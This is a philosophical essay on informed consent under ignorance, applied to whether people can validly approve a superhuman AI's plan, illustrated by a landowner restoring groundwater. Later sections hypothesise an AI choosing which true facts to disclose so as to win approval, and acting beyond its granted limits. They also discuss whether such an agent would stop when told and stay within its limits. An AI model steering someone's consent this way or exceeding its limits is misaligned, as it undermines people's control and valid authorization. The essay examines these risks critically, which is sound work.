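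This is a difficulty for the view that valid consent requires at least description understanding. Dougherty considers two arguments for that requirement. The first is that people give permission intentionally, and nobody can intentionally permit an act without knowing which act they are permitting. The second is that a person's understanding determines which acts their consent covers, so without it the consent would not cover any act. Cameron appears to be a counterexample to both.

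Defenders of the requirement can reply that Cameron does have some understanding. If Taylor punched Cameron, Cameron would reasonably say that they had not agreed to that. Cameron must therefore have had a rough class of acts in mind and consented to any act in that class.

Suppose that Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, making Cameron's fingers curl involuntarily. Cameron had no idea that this was possible, so they could not have had it in mind. Yet they still seem to have consented to it. A determined defender could reply that Cameron did not consent but that Taylor may do it anyway, because Cameron wanted a new experience and consent to something so new is impossible. Dougherty leans towards the defenders but thinks the argument is finely balanced.

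A simpler explanation may be that Cameron understood their permission by its limits rather than its contents. They would be permitting anything brief, harmless and meant kindly, which covers the tendon but not the punch, and a person can understand that description without being able to list everything that fits it. But Cameron would also have to trust Taylor to stay within the limits, and would need to know something about the risks to know what the permission covers.

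One commenter on the Buffalo page points out that many patients tell their doctors not to disclose the prognosis or treatment, but to treat them as they would a son or daughter. Dougherty holds that someone who agrees to a surprise waives the right to know what it is and releases the other person from the duty to tell them. Patients who ask not to know seem to do the same, though an operation can harm them much more than a friend's surprise can.

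### Choosing not to learn and failing to learn

Dougherty has separate principles for people who do not try to understand and people who try and fail. Under the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, a consent-giver can choose not to learn some of the facts that a consent-receiver must disclose, and this ignorance does not invalidate the consent if the disclosure was good enough. Most of us rely on something like this when we tick a box to say we have read the terms and conditions. Dougherty thinks we are responsible for our ignorance if the terms are of reasonable length. Similarly, a pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a sign at the waste site and walks on cannot blame the officials for his ignorance of the rest.

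The Assumed Risk Principle applies to people who do their best to understand the facts and still cannot. If someone tells a researcher that they did not understand the information sheet, the researcher may have to talk them through it, but does not have to keep explaining indefinitely. For some facts, if the person realizes that they cannot grasp them and wants to go ahead anyway, they can take on the risks of not understanding, and their consent is valid.

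One objection is that nobody can accept a risk they do not know about. Athletes who play contact sports can accept the risk of brain damage because they know that concussions can cause it. A novice scuba diver who has never heard that water pressure rises with depth does not know that the pressure can injure them, so it is hard to see how they could have accepted that danger.

Dougherty answers that we can know that a risk exists, and roughly how likely and how bad it is, without knowing what it is. Suppose the instructor says, "There's a small chance that you'll be badly hurt, for reasons I can't get across to you." The diver can now weigh that danger in deciding whether to dive. Similarly, a patient can learn that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without understanding what they are.

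This answers the objection for people who know the size of a risk and lack only an explanation of it. It does not help someone who is unaware of any risk or has no idea how large it is. Dougherty accepts this limit. The refugee cannot take responsibility for not knowing that the risks exist or how serious they are, but could take responsibility for not knowing exactly what kind of injury the medic might cause.

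We also probably cannot always tell people how bad an outcome would be for them without telling them what it is. Sterility would be a disaster for some patients and unimportant to others. A doctor who can say only that there is a 5% chance of "something fairly bad" has had to judge how bad it is, perhaps by the doctor's own values. The answer works best for outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way, such as death or severe pain.

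### Being ignorant and being wrong

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people proposed challenge trials, in which researchers would deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines* (Keren and Lev, 2020) joined the debate over whether anyone could validly consent to such uncertain risks. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* reports that Keren and Lev have since argued that false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but ignorance does not, and it disagrees with them about false beliefs.

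There is a good reason to treat false beliefs and ignorance differently. A volunteer who wrongly believes that the virus is harmless to young people cannot allow for the mistake, because they do not know that they are making it. But a volunteer who knows that they have no idea how dangerous the virus is can ask more questions, insist on a bed near an intensive care unit, or stay at home.

This distinction changes how we should read the evidence about poor understanding. In the survey of American cancer patients mentioned earlier, some wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best, and a larger group were unsure. If valid consent requires knowing that the treatment had not been proved best, the consent of both groups is in doubt. If only false beliefs threaten consent, the patients who were unsure may have validly consented. Similarly, a doctor checking a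 patient's understanding should try again to explain if the patient says "I'm sure it's safe", but may not need to if the patient says "I don't know whether it's safe, but I want to try it".

But some people who have no false belief are still unaware of their own ignorance. The refugee may never have thought about paralysis. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* gives the example of an eighteenth-century surgeon who could not have wondered how to sterilize the operating theater because he had no concept of sterilization. People cannot allow for a danger that has never occurred to them, just as they cannot allow for a mistake. But they can wonder whether there are dangers they haven't thought of, and a doctor can prompt them to wonder by saying that the treatment may have undiscovered risks.

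We can test Dougherty's verdict on the refugee with a variation of the case. Suppose the medic conveys by gestures that every option is dangerous and that there is no way to explain how dangerous. The refugee understands this, thinks for a moment, and gives a thumbs-up. They still do not know the size of the risks, so Dougherty would presumably say that their consent is invalid. But it looks better than the original thumbs-up. Part of the problem with the original seems to be that the refugee did not know there was anything else to consider.

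A case in Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, challenges the view that consent is invalid when it relies on a false belief about something important. Dr. Smith offers Mr. Williams a new diabetes drug and tells him everything she knows about it. She has no reason to suspect that the entire supply contains a toxin. He takes the drug and is poisoned. Kious and colleagues think his consent was valid because she did everything she could reasonably be expected to do to help him decide. But Mr. Williams presumably assumed that the drug was clean and would have refused it otherwise, so the view implies that his consent was invalid, however careful his doctor was.

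One could accept that result and add that Dr. Smith is not to blame. But false beliefs of this kind are common. Whenever something goes wrong that neither party had considered, the person who consented had probably assumed it would not happen. Defenders of the distinction need to say which of these assumptions invalidate consent, or they will have to treat much more consent as invalid than they expected.

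*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* avoids the problem by holding that neither false beliefs nor ignorance makes a person's decisions or actions less autonomous. If this is right, Miguel decided autonomously even though he was wrong about the vaccine, and anyone who thinks his consent was invalid needs a reason other than a lack of autonomy. Dougherty's two principles could provide one. They concern whether a consent-receiver can justify an act by appealing to someone's choice, and the receiver may be unable to do so even if the choice was autonomous.

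### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

A doctor can usually reduce a patient's ignorance by explaining more, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences involve a kind of ignorance that no explanation can remove. These experiences teach us something we could not have learned any other way, change our core values, or do both. Her examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. We cannot tell beforehand how good or bad such an experience would be for us. If it would also change what we care about, we do not know whether to judge it by our present values or the ones we would have afterwards.

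Paul was writing about rational choice, but others have applied her argument to consent, especially to treatment with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin. Patients cannot know what a psychedelic experience is like until they have one. If they must understand the experience to consent to it, it seems nobody can consent to a first dose. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) raises this problem. According to Kious and colleagues, Jacobs also argues that a person facing such an experience cannot make an authentic decision, because they would have to set aside their own values in anticipation of values they do not yet have.

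Kious and colleagues reply that nobody had tested whether psychedelic experiences are transformative in Paul's sense, although studies had found that people often describe them as deeply meaningful. In one study, observers still noticed positive changes in participants' behavior up to two months later. Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues looked for the features Paul describes in interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty reported insights that seemed inaccessible without the drugs, and 25 reported changes in their identity, values, desires or, most commonly, behavior. These results suggest that such transformations do occur, although people who feel that they could not have learned something any other way may be wrong about that.

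Kious and colleagues also argue that the objection would rule out too many cases of consent. Nobody knows exactly what it is like to lose a limb, take an antidepressant or live with an electrode in the brain until it happens to them, yet patients can plainly consent to all of these. Patients can learn a good deal from similar experiences they have had and from other people's accounts. On this view, an experience can be more or less transformative.

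This is a convincing reply to the claim that consent is impossible. It shows that valid consent does not require patients to know what the experience will be like, but it leaves open what they must know instead. Dougherty's answer about unknown risks does not settle this, because it requires people to know roughly how bad an outcome would be, which Paul thinks they cannot know. Statistics may not supply the missing knowledge. If 90% of patients are glad that they took a drug, but the drug changed what they value, a new patient does not know whether taking it would be good by their present standards.

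A better answer is that people can use their present values to decide whether to risk changing them. Kious and colleagues point out that someone who does not care about their health may want to become a person who does, and may choose to do things that will bring about that change. One of these three writers has no interest in taking a psychedelic, largely because they like their current values and don't want to lose them. This writer does not know what the experience would be like, but knows enough to have a reason to refuse it. A patient who is desperate to escape a long depression may have an equally good reason to accept.

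Such patients therefore need to understand how much they do not know. Kious and colleagues recommend telling them that the experience may be profound or mystical, may change their beliefs or values, and may also be disappointing or horrible. This is still a form of context understanding, but it covers the range of possible outcomes rather than what any of them would be like.

Kious and colleagues go further than Dougherty in thinking that people can validly consent even when they know nothing about how likely the different outcomes are. The choice may not be rational, because there are no decisive reasons either way, but it need not be irrational. A person can simply pick, which Dougherty would not allow the refugee to do.

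The two positions may be compatible, because the medic knows the probabilities, while nobody knows them in the cases that Kious and colleagues have in mind. If the medic disregards the thumbs-up and acts in the refugee's interests, the refugee benefits from what the medic knows. But if no one has any idea how likely the outcomes are, nobody is better placed than the patient to choose, and we would gain little by taking the decision away from them. This would also help to explain why the patient of 1900 could validly consent. If so, the consent of someone who knows that they do not understand is most doubtful when the person asking for it understands what they do not and cannot explain it to them.

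### Known ignorance in contract law

Courts have dealt with known ignorance for a long time, mostly in disputes about money. A person who makes a contract because of a serious mistake can sometimes get out of it, but not if they bore the risk of that mistake. Section 154 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law, lists three ways a party can bear that risk. The parties may have agreed who bears it, or a court may assign it to one of them because that is reasonable in the circumstances. Under paragraph (b), the risk also falls on a party who is aware, when making the contract, of having only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but "treats his limited knowledge as sufficient".

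Suppose you buy a locked trunk at an auction, knowing that you have no idea what is in it. If it turns out to be full of old newspapers, you cannot demand your money back. Page states a similar rule in *The Law of Contracts*, an older treatise. Someone who knows that they lack exact knowledge of a material fact cannot escape the contract just because the fact is not what they had hoped.

Under section 157, a person who was at fault in failing to discover the facts can still get relief, unless they failed to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. So a buyer who never thought to check may be better off than one who thought about it and decided not to. This makes sense if people who know that they are gambling have accepted the chance of losing, though it seems odd if the aim is to reward care.

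Section 154(b) is less demanding than Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle, because the buyer of the trunk does not need to know how likely they are to be disappointed or by how much. But we cannot infer from a rule about who bears a loss when one person may cut another open. The buyer knows roughly the most they can lose, which is what they paid, while a patient who agrees to an operation without knowing the risks has no such limit on what they could lose.

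The law of battery may nevertheless treat known ignorance similarly. Under section 892B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, consent can be ineffective if the person was substantially mistaken about the harm to expect and the other party knew of the mistake. A patient who says "I don't know what could go wrong, and I don't want to" is not obviously mistaken about anything.

### Approving what an agent has done

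In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. If an agent does something without permission, the principal can ratify it, which means approving it afterwards so that it counts as authorized from the start. Section 4.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* deals with principals who ratify without knowing all the material facts.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quotes the official comments on this rule in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), an opinion by Judge Sandra Ikuta. Principals who lack knowledge of the material facts are not bound unless they chose to ratify "with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". A comment on section 4.06 adds that principals also take the risk of not knowing if they knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and ratified without investigating.

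For example, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves the agent's purchase without inspecting it. The principal has accepted the risk that it needs expensive rewiring, even if they never thought about the wiring. The first rule requires people to know that they are ignorant, while the second can bind people who only had good reason to suspect that they were. Only the first rule fits Dougherty's idea that people take on a risk by choosing to go ahead without understanding it.

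Kristensen received an unlawful text message advertising loans and sued several companies, claiming that they had ratified it by accepting the business it brought in. One of them, Click Media, had hired the firm that sent the message. Their contract allowed advertising by text and required the firm to obey the law. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the message, because it did not know that the firm was breaking the law, and hiring a firm to do an ordinary kind of marketing gave it no reason to investigate.

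Other statements of the rule make less allowance for a principal who knows that they lack information. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification* (2025), requires the principal to have had "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". DeMott writes in *Ratification* that the principal must be informed of all material facts. She does not mention the Restatement's exception there, although she was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter.

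DeMott contrasts this with permission given in advance, which can be much more general. A principal may authorize everything an agent does without knowing the terms of any particular deal. The difference is sensible because the terms may be unknown to everyone before the agent acts. Afterwards, the agent can usually report the facts, so the principal has less need to decide in ignorance.

General permission has limits when the agent's own interests conflict with the principal's. Suppose an agent wants to sell the principal a house that the agent secretly owns. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), the principal can consent to the sale, but the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that the agent knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The agent may leave out facts that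 the principal has indicated they already know or do not want to know.

This comes close to Dougherty's Voluntary Ignorance Principle, since the agent must be ready to disclose and the principal may decline to listen. But even a principal who declines to listen must consent to a specific transaction, or to a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. Like Cameron, who agreed to a surprise but not to a punch, the principal can remain ignorant of the details without permitting whatever the agent chooses to do.

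## Whether approving a superhuman AI's plan can give it authority

A principal who has enough time, or a good enough lawyer, can usually come to understand what a human agent proposes. With an AI system far more capable than any person, this may no longer be true. Such a system might draw up a plan that no human being could follow, and somebody would still have to say yes or no to it. A skeptic could argue that saying yes would achieve nothing:

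1. An approval gives a plan authority only if it is valid consent.
2. Consent to a plan is valid only if the person who gives it grasps the plan's consequences.
3. Nobody can grasp the consequences of a superhuman AI's plan.
4. So nobody's approval can give such a plan authority.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody could control a superintelligent system, made a similar point in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024). The host suggested that Yampolskiy would not accept even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and Yampolskiy replied that he had no right to accept it for eight billion other people. He said they could not accept it themselves either, because nobody can predict or explain the system, so "they cannot give you a meaningful consent".

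He was talking about whether anyone may run a system that could kill everybody, and he treats smaller gambles differently. In the same Future of Life Institute interview, he doesn't object to an investor taking an 80% chance of making good money and a 20% chance of losing the stake. An argument that covers every superhuman plan, however modest, is broader than his.

Yampolskiy has also tried to prove something close to the claim that people can't understand a superhuman AI's plans. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

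This rules out predicting all of its decisions, but we could still predict some. A weak chess player can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that we can do better than chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. The developers of the game-playing system AlphaZero knew that it would try to win, even though they did not know which moves it would choose.

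The proof also applies only to someone who has to guess what the system will do. Someone who has to approve a plan can ask. But they might hear every step and still not see where the steps lead or why they should work. Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more relevant to this problem, because it argues that some of a superintelligence's decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. That may well be true, but consent has never required a completely accurate explanation. Patients can validly consent to an operation even though the surgeon's description leaves out nearly everything that will happen to their cells.

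The skeptic's argument therefore depends on what it means to grasp a plan's consequences. If it means foreseeing every important effect, we should reject the claim that consent requires it, because otherwise nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug. If it means knowing the main risks, benefits and alternatives, many philosophers would agree that consent requires it, but people may be able to know these things about some superhuman plans.

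### A plan for an estate

Suppose the wells on a landowner's estate are running dry, and an AI system that knows far more than any hydrologist offers a plan to restore the groundwater. The system marks on a map the land it will alter, sets a limit on what it will spend, and tells her there is a 5% chance of losing up to £200,000. She has asked why the plan works, but the system cannot explain it in a way she can follow. She understands the map, the spending limit and the odds, and she approves. Assume for now that the plan affects nobody else's water.

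Her approval looks valid on Millum and Bromwich's account. She knows that she is giving permission, how to refuse, and that she is permitting work on that land and spending up to that limit. On their account she need not understand the risks or purposes, and they would treat the reason the plan works in much the same way. If the AI stays inside the boundary and the budget, it does not wrong her by digging, even if the water never comes back.

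But suppose she imagines trenches and pumps, while the AI intends to seed the soil with engineered bacteria that change how it holds water. Both would alter the land. As with Vincent and the needle, whether she has permitted the bacteria depends on whether she took "alter" to mean any physical change or only the kind of work contractors do. She could settle this by asking about bacteria, because she knows what bacteria are. If the AI used a method she had no word for, she might never think to ask the question that would reveal the misunderstanding.

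Faden and Beauchamp would require her to understand the material facts. She knows how much she could lose and how likely that is. She also needs to know what else she could do, such as hiring a human hydrologist or using less water, and roughly how well that would work. She probably doesn't need to know the mechanism, any more than a patient needs to know the chemistry of an anesthetic. Her approval could then be an autonomous authorization if the AI has told her everything material, though her only evidence of that is the AI's own assurance.

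On Miller and Wertheimer's account, how much she must understand depends on how rich she is. If she can easily afford to lose £200,000 and the plan is a good bet, it would be unfair to exclude her because she cannot follow the hydrology. If the loss would make her lose the estate, the AI must do more to explain the plan and test whether she has understood, but it has already explained the plan as well as it can. The account requires the most understanding when the stakes are highest, which is also when people have most reason to want help from something more capable than themselves.

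Miller and Wertheimer could answer that fairness does not demand the impossible. But they limit what researchers must do partly out of fairness to the researchers, and it is not clear that making an AI system wait is unfair to it. The company that runs the system might object, but its wish to proceed is a poor reason to require less of the system when someone could lose her home.

Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle seems to fit the landowner best. Unlike the refugee, who shared no language with the medic and did not know the size of any risk, she knows how likely a loss is and how bad it could be, and lacks only an explanation. She has tried to understand the plan, knows she has failed, and still wants to go ahead. If the AI's figures are right, it is hard to see what else she would need to know to take on the risk.

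But the figures come from the AI. Relying on them is not in itself a mistake, since we take most of what we know about risk on somebody's word. A novice diver, though, can also compare an instructor's warning with accident statistics or ask another instructor. The landowner could look at the AI's record, but she would need a long one. Even if the true risk of loss were 5% per project, the AI would complete 20 similar projects without a loss 36% of the time. At a true risk of 10%, it would still do so 12% of the time. To rule out a risk above 5% with 95% confidence, she would need 59 similar projects without a loss. If the plan is of a new kind, there will not be that many similar projects to check.

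An insurer might agree to cover any damage above £200,000, and then she would not have to trust the AI about the most she could lose. But insurance replaces only money, so if the plan killed an old wood that she loved, a payout would not make up for it. She would have underestimated how bad the outcome could be by relying on the £200,000 figure.

### Options for which we have no concepts

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that we could give sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI, because its options may not fit our concepts. He cannot give a direct example, since no human can describe an option that no human could think of. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through several of these humans' memoirs. The ants stand for us and the humans for the AI.

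In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and drop them next to ant colonies to spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants before they are speared. The ants would rather have no humans around than live like this, but nobody can explain the situation to them because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

Conitzer is writing about how to direct an AI, but his story can also test the view that consent is a waiver. Suppose the ants had given the humans permission to defend them from anteaters. For Millum and Bromwich, a permission covers only what both sides understood by it, so it covers less when one side lacks a relevant concept. Nothing the ants understood by the permission would include a farm, so they did not permit the farms, which seems the right result.

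The drawback is that the AI may do only things that we can recognize. Another of Conitzer's memoirs describes humans under this restriction. They may study the world freely, but may take only actions that make sense to ants. When a fungus spreads, they steer infected ants away from the colony. They could make an antifungal, but they are not allowed to use it because ants could not understand it, and many colonies collapse. A landowner who permits only the methods she can picture may likewise end up with dry wells.

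She could instead say what the AI must leave alone and permit everything else. Cameron, who agreed to a surprise, seemed to consent in roughly this way. In Conitzer's version, the humans may not change the ant hill but may do as they like elsewhere. To protect the ants, who do not know that other planets exist, the humans build laboratories on Mars and begin to spread through the galaxy. Setting such limits may be the best the ants can do, but the limits protect only what the ants could name.

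A limit can also fail because it refers to something that doesn't exist. Conitzer mentions a problem, raised by others, that people might care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knew there were no ghosts would then be in a difficult position. Similarly, if the landowner forbade the AI to disturb the underground river beneath her orchard, and there was only damp gravel there, she and the AI would have to work out what she was trying to protect.

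In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Even if the Council is right, the ants have not authorized the trip. Like the refugee's medic, the Council can only act in their interests. Conitzer also doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants who could understand physics would no longer be much like ants.

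The comparison with ants may exaggerate our difficulty. Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligent AI will not be so far ahead of us, and that a very talented person who spent a lifetime on one subject, with help from AI, could almost keep up. He is skeptical, noting that after a century we still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But patients validly consent to MRI scans, which depend on quantum physics, without understanding any of it. They know they will lie in a noisy tube and that the magnet can pull on metal implants.

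The landowner, unlike the ants, can also wonder whether there is something she doesn't understand. This matters for consent because she can ask the AI whether the plan will have any effect that she would object to if she understood it. The AI can answer without explaining its method. The most important effect of the anteater scheme for the ants is that more of them will be eaten, and in one of the memoirs the humans do manage to tell the ants where predators are.

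An AI could use a method we cannot conceive of and still describe how its plan would affect our health, money or homes. The skeptic is too quick to conclude that, because we cannot understand how a plan works, we cannot grasp its consequences. The skeptic's argument is much stronger for plans that would change our lives in ways we have no words for, but few people who want their wells refilled want a plan of that kind.

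### Consent to opaque medical AI

Doctors already use AI systems whose workings nobody can fully explain, and patients may not know when they do. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025), informed consent law in the United States and many other places does not explicitly require doctors to disclose that they used AI.

The philosopher Sam Director distinguishes two kinds of informed consent to medical AI, according to the University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025). Patients give first-order consent when they can learn the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis and recommended treatment. They give higher-order consent when they cannot learn how the AI reached its conclusions but know how reliable it is. Director argues that higher-order consent is morally worthwhile and compatible with opaque AI.

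If the landowner knows how reliable the AI is, she can give something like higher-order consent. But her position is worse than that of a patient whose appendix an AI has flagged. The patient may have no idea why the AI flagged it, but knows what it means to have an appendix out. With a superhuman plan, the landowner may understand neither the AI's reasons nor the act she is authorizing.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, also think hospitals can use opaque AI, and that they should judge a system by how risky it is, not by whether anyone can interpret it. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, for example, without fully understanding how it works, because there is good evidence that it relieves pain.

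Allen and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the probability of a harm, its severity, and the uncertainty of both estimates. Uncertainty is one divided by confidence, which runs from zero to one. They do not apply this to money, but we can apply it to the estate. A 5% chance of losing £200,000 comes to £10,000 if we are fully confident in both figures, £20,000 if our confidence is 0.5, and £100,000 if it is 0.1. They calculate benefits the same way, which taken literally would make a benefit count for more the less we knew about it. They cannot have intended that, but they are surely right that a risk estimate is of little use until we know how much to trust it.

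For medical systems, this confidence can come from clinical trials, past data and expert opinion. Allen and colleagues want an ethics committee to approve riskier systems, and they want people to check those systems' output. Where patients deal with the AI directly, the hospital should offer it as a choice and can tell them how confident its clinicians are in the AI. Patients who refuse can get standard care.

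Most of this is missing on the estate. Researchers try a new drug on volunteers before most patients take it, but nobody has tried this plan before. The landowner can find out how the AI's other plans went, though a good record on easy problems may not be strong evidence of how it does on hard ones. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy contrasts an AI that schedules flights with one that does new physics. We can test the flight scheduler for foreseeable mistakes, such as a departure after the date when the traveler needs to arrive. He doesn't think we can guarantee that whatever the physics system invents will be harmless. Restoring groundwater probably falls between the two. Human experts can list many of the ways to damage an aquifer and check the plan for each, even if they could not have come up with the plan.

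*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* focuses more on whether patients decide voluntarily. It draws on republican political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. On this view, some uses of opaque AI respect patients' autonomy, but only if patients still decide voluntarily. This condition is hard to meet when the patient, or the landowner, depends on the AI for nearly everything they know about the decision.

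### Disclosure that persuades

An AI that knew thousands of facts about its plan would have to leave most of them out when explaining it to the landowner. According to Millum and Bromwich, the AI would control her decision if it hid a fact that it had reason to think would change her mind. But a sufficiently capable AI might not need to hide anything she would expect to hear. If it could predict how she would react to each true statement, it could choose the ones that would lead her to agree.

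Every adviser selects what to say, so selection alone cannot amount to control, or nobody could consent to anything an expert proposed. The reason for the selection matters more. A doctor who mentions the risks that patients usually want to hear about is helping them decide, while an AI that mentions the same risks to win approval is trying to steer the decision. If both lists are the same, the landowner may have nothing to complain of, but she cannot tell whether the AI chose its list to help her decide or to win her approval.

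The plan may also have effects that the AI cannot describe in any terms she knows. The AI would not be voluntarily withholding these, so its failure to describe them would not be control in Millum and Bromwich's sense. But it can still tell her that they exist. If it doesn't, she will probably assume there are none.

AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from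 a British fundraising firm at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. In the experiments, coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. That finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect consent by making AI systems disclose more. The landowner might read 50 pages of true and relevant facts and be more willing to approve the plan without understanding it any better. A short list of facts may serve her better.

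Someone who has been persuaded can still consent. People who change their minds because they heard good reasons are deciding as they should, and the people who gave to Save the Children may have been glad they did. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also persuade people of things that are false. This happened even though the study's consent form told participants before the conversations that some of the information might be inaccurate. A general warning that the AI could be wrong would therefore not do much to protect the landowner.

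She also cannot assume that she understands a plan because the AI's explanation convinced her. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) analyzed the answers of 1,269 people who had received advice on a moral question. The advice came with or without an argument, and was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. It influenced people's judgments whether or not it included an argument. If people follow advice about as readily without reasons as with them, the reasons may not be what persuades them.

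Allen and colleagues discuss Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would explain surgery to patients and seek their consent. They worry that it could tailor what it says to a patient's emotions, by design or by accident, and so make the patient's decision less than voluntary. A drug company could use a similar chatbot to recruit people for its trials.

The skeptic can argue more strongly from the AI's ability to persuade the landowner than from her failure to understand the consequences. We can doubt that valid consent requires understanding consequences, but all the accounts agree that people must not be under someone else's control when they consent. If the landowner cannot tell whether the AI informed her or steered her, she cannot be sure that her approval is valid, even on Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account. Her consent may still be valid, though, if the AI gave her an honest summary.

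She would have more reason for confidence if someone other than the AI questioned the plan before she approved it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists what somebody should be able to ask about a serious recommendation from a system we cannot fully examine: what the system optimized, what evidence it omitted, how it could still fail, and whether it answered the question people actually asked. A hydrologist could ask the AI these questions without being able to follow the whole plan. Another AI system might do it better, but only if it did not share the first one's mistakes or its interest in getting the plan approved.

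### Approving a plan, a goal or an agent

So far the landowner has approved a plan. She could instead approve only a goal, or put the AI in charge of her water and let it decide what to do. She needs to know different things in each case.

A person who approves a goal, such as restoring the groundwater, may understand it perfectly and still have authorized few of the actions that could achieve it. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and thinks the great majority are unsafe. An AI might restore the groundwater by demolishing the person's house and drilling through the cellar, but approving the goal does not amount to agreeing to that.

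A detailed plan avoids this problem because it specifies the acts she is permitting. But if the AI strikes rock where it expected clay, it must either stop and ask her again or do something she has not approved. It could try to list in advance what it would do in every situation, but the list might run to thousands of cases, and she would understand even less of it than of the original plan.

She could instead make the AI her agent for a year, with the same boundary and spending limit. She would not know what it was going to do, and could not know if it were much more capable than she is. Yampolskiy uses the name Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for the idea that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one. A source he quotes concludes that anyone who designs such an agent must approve the design "without knowing the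 other agent's exact future actions".

According to Vinge's Principle, we cannot predict a superhuman agent's actions, so if we approve it at all, we must do so on other grounds. This does not show that approving the agent makes everything it does permissible. To show that approval can give it authority, we need something like Faden and Beauchamp's view that a patient can authorize a doctor to make all treatment decisions. Like that patient, the landowner would have to know what her agent may do and how badly things could turn out.

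Someone who approves an agent therefore needs to understand the agent more than its plans. The landowner needs to know what the AI is trying to achieve and for whom, whether it will stay within its limits when breaking them would get better results, and whether it will stop when she tells it to. She can understand these questions without knowing any hydrology.

Getting reliable answers is harder. Yampolskiy quotes researchers who think we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. People can read some of the reasoning that today's models write out, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways oversight could get worse as systems improve. For now, the landowner would have to rely mostly on the AI's record and on limits someone else enforces. For example, her bank can refuse payments above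 the spending limit without understanding what the AI is trying to buy.

Another advantage of an agent is that she can dismiss it. If the AI starts doing things she dislikes, she can withdraw her permission, after which it no longer acts with her authority. This helps only if she notices in time and can undo the damage. Withdrawing permission would let her stop paying for pumps, but it wouldn't remove bacteria already in the soil. It would therefore make sense to let the AI take reversible steps on its own and require it to ask her before doing anything permanent.

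She still doesn't understand what the AI will do within these limits, so some philosophers might object that the limits merely hide her ignorance. But a patient who lets a surgeon decide during an operation how much tissue to remove doesn't know how much that will be, and has still given a real but limited permission. If the AI discovers halfway through that it could save the wells by digging in a field outside the boundary, it has to ask her first, even if it can predict that she will say yes.

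## Plans that affect people who have not consented

The landowner can approve the AI's plan for her estate because the land and the money are hers. If the plan would also drain a neighbor's well, her approval does not permit the AI to drain it, however well she understands the hydrology.

Every account of consent limits what people can authorize to what their own rights and powers allow. For Millum and Bromwich, people can waive only their own rights. For Faden and Beauchamp, people who authorize something can use only the rights and powers they already have. Someone can also waive another person's rights if they have the power to do so, as when a patient appoints a friend to make medical decisions. The law gives parents a similar but limited power over young children. They can agree to a child's appendectomy but cannot sell the child's kidney.

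Nobody needs our consent to do something that harms us without infringing our rights. A baker who opens a shop opposite another bakery may put its owner out of business, but doesn't need the owner's permission. So before asking who must consent to an AI's plan, we need to know whose rights it would infringe, and we can't learn that from a theory of what people must understand to give valid consent.

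Suppose a town asks a superhuman AI to redesign its flood defenses. The AI's plan would protect 9,000 homes but divert water so that 40 others flood more often. Those 40 households have a complaint that the ruined baker lacks, because the town would be sending water into their homes. The 9,000 protected households cannot waive that complaint for them.

### The veto dilemma

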